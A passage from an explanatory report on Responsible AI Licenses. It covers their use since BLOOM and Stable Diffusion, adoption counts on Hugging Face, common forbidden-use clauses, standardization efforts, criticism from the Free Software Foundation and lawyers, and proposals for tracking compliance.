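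A license can still change behavior without a lawsuit if people obey it. According to the paper, lawyers at software companies routinely examine licenses before their colleagues use outside code, so a cautious company would probably notice a ban on surveillance and might look for another system. People intent on harm will ignore the terms, as the law firm Slaughter and May pointed out about the first templates in *Responsible AI Licences*. The licenses therefore seem most likely to influence companies that already worry about legal risk. That is a smaller effect than the word "enforceable" suggests, but it could matter because large companies build many of the systems that affect the public.

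The same legal checks make the licenses harder to adopt. Lawyers would have to study each new set of restrictions, and some code can't legally be combined. Version 3 of the GPL, a widely used open-source license, requires anyone who passes on the code to pass on the same freedoms, so a developer can't add a surveillance ban to it. The Apache 2.0 license, however, allows new terms on modified versions.

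Contractor and his co-authors want to let developers choose their own restrictions, which adds to this burden because hundreds of different licenses would confuse users and create a lot of legal work. They propose shared collections of clauses and community standards, and hope that a few licenses will become popular, as happened with open-source software. This would make the licenses easier to understand and use, but would give each developer less freedom to decide what counts as responsible.

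## How have Responsible AI Licenses been used, standardized and criticized?

Responsible AI Licenses came into wide use in 2022, when the makers of two well-known models, BLOOM and Stable Diffusion, chose them. By January 2024, more than 40,000 models used one. There is much less evidence on whether people comply with the licenses.

### From BLOOM to OpenRAIL

In 2022, a research collaboration called BigScience released BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters. The model's license, which the RAIL Initiative helped write, forbids uses such as breaking the law, spreading verifiably false information and predicting whether a person will commit a crime.

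The initiative's earlier licenses were for source code and finished software, but BigScience was mainly sharing BLOOM's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. People can reuse weights without copying them exactly, either by fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own data) or by distilling it (training another model to imitate its answers). The drafters therefore had to define which new models are derivatives of BLOOM, and they addressed both methods in their definition. They put no restrictions on the source code because BigScience had obtained it under ordinary open-source terms.

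That August, Contractor and three co-authors proposed a naming scheme in the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*. One co-author, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, was a lawyer at Hugging Face, whose website hosts most publicly shared AI models. Under the scheme, a license is a RAIL if it forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes the work on to include at least the same restrictions. Letters after the name show what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for applications, M for models and S for source code. A RAIL-MS, for example, covers a model and its source code.

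The prefix "Open" means that the owner charges nothing and lets people license their own versions under any terms that keep the restrictions. The AI Pubs RAIL, which the initiative offers to researchers publishing papers, lacks the prefix because it allows only research. On 26 August, Contractor and Muñoz Ferrandis presented the BigScience OpenRAIL-M, a general version of the BLOOM license that any developer could apply to a model.

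To explain how restrictions pass to derivatives, the RAIL Initiative gives the example of a company that fine-tunes someone else's model to run a chatbot. The fine-tuned model is a derivative, so the original restrictions still apply to it. The company can sell the chatbot on commercial terms, but its contract with each customer must include those restrictions. Copyleft licenses such as the GPL work in a similar way, except that they pass on freedoms.

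Other projects soon adapted the text. Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions, came out in August 2022 under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, according to the Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI*. The license's drafters rewrote the preamble and removed two of the BigScience restrictions. BigCode, which builds code-writing models, made its own version and used it for StarCoder. SIL International wrote a RAIL for language models that represent indigenous languages, to prevent uses that might harm their speakers.

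The BigScience and CreativeML licenses required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of a model. The drafters meant this for emergencies in which an old version turned out to be dangerous, but some developers read it as a duty to pay for every upgrade, even to a worse model. A later template, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped the clause.

### How many models have one

McDuff, Korjakow and ten colleagues, with Contractor listed last, counted the licenses on Hugging Face in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (2024). In September 2022, 209 models had a RAIL, about 1% of all licensed models. By January 2024, 41,700 did, or 24%, and only the Apache license was more common.

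Text-to-image models were the most common type with a RAIL, which the paper attributes to Stable Diffusion. Anyone who publishes a modified Stable Diffusion has to keep the restrictions, so a large part of the 41,700 total probably results from one choice by its makers. RAILs ranked lower by downloads, fourth behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses.

The share has since halved. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, from May 2025, McDuff, Korjakow, Kevin Klyman and Contractor looked at 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a license. RAILs made up 12.1% and open-source licenses 61.5%. If those percentages refer to the licensed models, as they must for the numbers to add up, about 79,000 models had a RAIL, nearly twice as many as sixteen months earlier.

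The authors describe this as increasing adoption, but the share fell even though the number rose. The fall may be larger than these figures show. The authors say they treat all licenses with behavioral-use clauses as RAILs, so their 2025 figure may include company licenses such as Meta's, which the 2024 count listed separately.

Those company licenses cover some of the best-known models, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and DeepSeek-V3. Each company wrote its own terms, which included a list of forbidden uses. Meta also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate license for Llama 2, so the Llama 2 license would not be "Open" under Contractor's scheme. The lists overlap in content with the RAIL templates, though neither paper establishes that the companies got the idea from the RAIL Initiative.

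Some developers have moved away from use restrictions. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT license, which has none. The Allen Institute for AI removed the use restrictions from Dolma, a collection of training text, and could then release the models it trained on Dolma under Apache 2.0. The makers of Stable Diffusion switched to an open-source license and later switched back. IBM, Contractor's employer, releases its Granite models under an open-source license without behavioral-use clauses.

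### What the licenses forbid

The 2024 paper also compared 77 clauses from eight licenses, including those for BLOOM, Llama 2 and GRID, a robotics platform. It sorted the clauses into 22 recurring restrictions, and the table lists some of them.

| Forbidden use | Licenses that include it, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Breaking any law | 7 |
| Defaming or harassing people | 7 |
| Exploiting or harming minors | 7 |
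| Publishing machine-made content without saying so | 7 |
| Discriminating by legally protected characteristics | 6 |
| Predicting crime and similar uses in policing, justice or immigration | 5 |
| Giving medical advice without accreditation or proper oversight | 4 |
| Building military weapons | 2 |
| Military surveillance | 2 |
| Live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement | 2 |
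| Inferring further personal information without consent | 1 |

Most of the common restrictions concern what a text or image generator might produce. Restrictions on surveillance are much less common, although the initiative's 2019 source-code license has a long clause on it. Only one of the eight licenses has a general ban on inferring personal information.

The authors also interviewed four people who had released AI projects under these licenses: two chief executives of startups, a research scientist and an AI director. All four wanted to share their work but worried about how it would be used. They had looked at existing open-source licenses and found them unsuitable. A roboticist, for example, wanted a ban on physical destruction, which ordinary software licenses don't contain. Another interviewee said writing a license was "not our expertise". A third had decided against modifying an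 open-source license because users would struggle to tell one version from another.

Four half-hour interviews can show why some people chose these licenses, but not how common their reasons are. The interviews also included only adopters, and a developer who had considered and rejected a RAIL might have said more about the drawbacks.

### Standard clauses and a license generator

In the 2024 paper, Contractor and his co-authors return to the problem that many different licenses would confuse users. Combining work makes this worse, because someone who builds on two models with different RAILs will probably have to follow the stricter restrictions. They still want some variation, since a medical model carries risks that a translation model doesn't. They propose "standardized customization", in which developers choose from a shared set of clauses with fixed wording.

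The RAIL Initiative built the RAIL License Generator and launched it in March 2024. Tim Korjakow led the development, and the initiative's *Announcing the RAIL License Generator* lists Contractor as one of three contributors. A developer picks a type of license (open, research-only or plain RAIL), says what it covers, and selects any extra restrictions. Ten clauses are compulsory and fifteen are optional. Each finished license has a unique number and a record of the template behind it, so that other software could later look up its terms.

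By 16 May 2025, people had used it to make 308 licenses, not counting obvious tests, for projects as different as medical analysis, self-driving cars and a 3D model from the games company Roblox. Research-only licenses were the most popular. More than half of the licenses covered models and nearly half covered source code, which somewhat surprised the authors because earlier licenses of this kind had mostly been for models or finished applications.

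About half of the users customized the clauses, which is good evidence that developers want a choice but also limits how standard the licenses can be. There were only 308 licenses, compared with roughly 79,000 models with a RAIL, so most developers probably use a ready-made text or inherit one from the model they started with.

The 2025 paper also finds that most of the main licenses share at least 10% of their two-word sequences with another license. This is weak evidence of agreement, since legal texts on the same subject would share many phrases anyway. The content of the clauses is stronger evidence. For instance, BigScience, Meta and Google all forbid harassment, though in different words.

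IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, began work on a standard for responsible AI licensing in September 2019 and set up a working group, P2840, in January 2020. IEEE's *Standard For Responsible AI Licensing* (2024), an active standard of 19 pages, is officially dated November 2024, probably when IEEE approved it, and went on sale in May 2025.

According to IEEE (2025), the standard specifies what a license may cover and what kinds of clauses every compliant license must include, and it allows additional clauses. It doesn't supply the legal text, because the project's scope ruled out requiring any specific wording. The standard should therefore make RAILs more similar in structure, but people will still need to read each one because the wording can differ considerably.

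Contractor lists the standard among his publications, but it is unclear what position he held in the working group.

### The dispute over openness

RAILs don't meet the Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition because they forbid some uses. The RAIL Initiative agrees that its licenses are not open source, but considers OpenRAILs "open" because people may reuse, adapt and sell the licensed work for any purpose the license doesn't forbid.

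Contractor, McDuff and Lee discussed the point with Luis Villa, a lawyer who has helped draft open-source licenses, in the webinar *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, some people argue that "open source" should keep its strict meaning and that models with restrictions need another name, such as "responsible source". That name would be clearer than "OpenRAIL", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for an open-source license.

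The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to run and change software, objects to the restrictions themselves, and in April 2026 it called RAILs "nonfree and unethical". Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes its argument that restrictions don't stop owners from using these licenses to exercise power over users. The foundation also complains that RAILs don't require developers to release the training data and source code that users need to control their computing. It would rather fight injustice through strong copyleft licenses and public support for free software.

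The complaint about training data is correct, but it applies equally to a model under Apache 2.0, which the foundation accepts as a free software license. McDuff and his co-authors point out that very few models meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, whose requirements include training data where possible.

The argument about power is harder to answer. In January 2025 the foundation had criticized Meta's license for Llama 3.1 on similar grounds, saying that it gives Meta powers that only elected governments should exercise, by making laws, as Slashdot's *Meta's License for Its Llama 3.1 AI Model* reports. Contractor and his co-authors accept in the 2024 paper that government is better placed to handle a new technology in the long term. They want licenses to fill the gap until laws are passed, and to cover the weaknesses of particular models, which general laws can't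 easily list.

The second part of that reply seems stronger than the first. The European Union's AI Act, which the paper calls "recently proposed", has since become law and bans some of the same uses, but no legislature is likely to write a rule about one translation model's error rate. The paper also presents behavioral-use clauses as an option rather than a requirement, so a developer who agrees with the foundation can use another license.

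### Vague terms and uncertain enforcement

In 2023 the lawyer Kate Downing wrote that some RAIL restrictions were so vague that a court would probably not enforce them. She also raised copyright misuse, a doctrine that lets a court refuse to enforce a copyright that its owner has extended too far. Another lawyer, Kyle Mitchell, answered the point about vagueness in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?* (2023), arguing that American contract law has no rule that deletes vague terms. Courts strike down vague criminal laws, but people choose to enter contracts, so judges interpret unclear terms, often with a dictionary. They can throw out a contract that is too indefinite, but they seldom do, and doing so would leave the user with no license.

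Mitchell also notes that IBM repeatedly asked for waivers from the JSON license and its "good, not evil" rule, which it would have had no reason to do if its lawyers had thought the rule meaningless. He compares vague terms to weapons with "splash damage", because careful companies stay well away from anything the terms might cover. This caution supports the hope of Contractor and his co-authors that restrictions will deter misuse without lawsuits, but it also means that vague clauses will put off some harmless users.

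Mitchell's own criticism, in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), is more damaging. He notes that the license makes each developer pass on the restrictions as an "enforceable provision" but doesn't say who can enforce it. Suppose BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and a customer uses the improved version to harass someone. Mitchell can't tell from the text whether the victim or BigScience could sue the customer, or whether the company would have to. He suggests that a stronger license could require companies to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations to the original developer, and could let the people harmed bring claims.

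The RAIL Initiative's advice on enforcement mostly covers what a model's owner can do. An owner who finds a violation should first contact the user, since it may be a mistake, and can then ask the website hosting the offending model to remove it. Outsiders can report violations too. Going to court should be the exception. This advice is sensible for the initiative's main example, a modified model published without the restrictions, because anyone can see it. It is little help against misuse on private servers and no help to the victim in Mitchell's example.

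The licenses may also have a weaker legal basis for models than for code. A speaker at the October 2022 panel *How can the society as a whole maintain control of AI systems?* warned that copyright may not cover some parts of an AI system, which could leave a license "toothless". If a court found that copyright does not cover a model's weights, the developer could still sue for breach of contract, but probably only people who had agreed to the license. Someone who got the weights from a third party might not have agreed to it.

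Muñoz Ferrandis was on the same panel, and another panelist credited him with the point that model cards, which describe what a model can and can't do, may matter at least as much as licenses. The panelist said that a license "can only set guardrails", while a model card helps people make finer judgments.

### Do people comply?

Contractor and his co-authors concede in the 2025 paper that tools for tracking compliance are "severely lacking". Existing scanners can find RAIL-licensed code inside another program but are much less useful for finding out what the program does. Large companies may be able to monitor how others use their models, but the university researchers and small organizations who used the generator to make many of the licenses may not. According to the paper, no court had tested the clauses by May 2025.

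Other researchers have measured a simpler kind of compliance, whether developers who build on a model keep its license restrictions. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, compared the licenses of 1.6 million models with those of 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a model went into an application, the application's developers removed restrictive clauses by choosing a permissive license. The figure covers restrictive licenses in general, so the rate for RAILs may be higher or lower, and a missing clause doesn't mean anyone has misused the model. But a RAIL depends on each developer passing its restrictions on to the next, and this study suggests that the first developer to build on a model often fails to do so.

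Jewitt and colleagues also built a prototype that checks licenses against almost 200 clauses and can resolve 86.4% of the license conflicts in applications. Software like this could detect when a developer accidentally drops a surveillance ban from a license, but not when a developer keeps the ban and ignores it.

*New Tools are Needed* proposes social and technical methods for detecting license violations. One is a public place to report them, modeled on the forums where programmers discuss open-source licenses. Another is fingerprinting, which gives a model a hidden response that its owner can later use to recognize a copy. A third is watermarking, which puts a detectable pattern into a model's output and could help trace a fake news story to a particular model. Neither fingerprinting nor watermarking would reveal much about a company that keeps both the model and its output private.

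The paper doesn't build or test any of these. Its two studies, of the generator and of Hugging Face, examine how developers choose licenses, so they are better evidence that interest exists than that tracking would work.

They also suggest that developers who can't detect misuse may try to make it impossible by training a model to fail at forbidden tasks. They cite a method called Circuit Breakers, which Contractor had already tested with David Yunis and others as a way to keep chatbots on topic. If the developer releases the weights, though, users may be able to undo the change by retraining the model.
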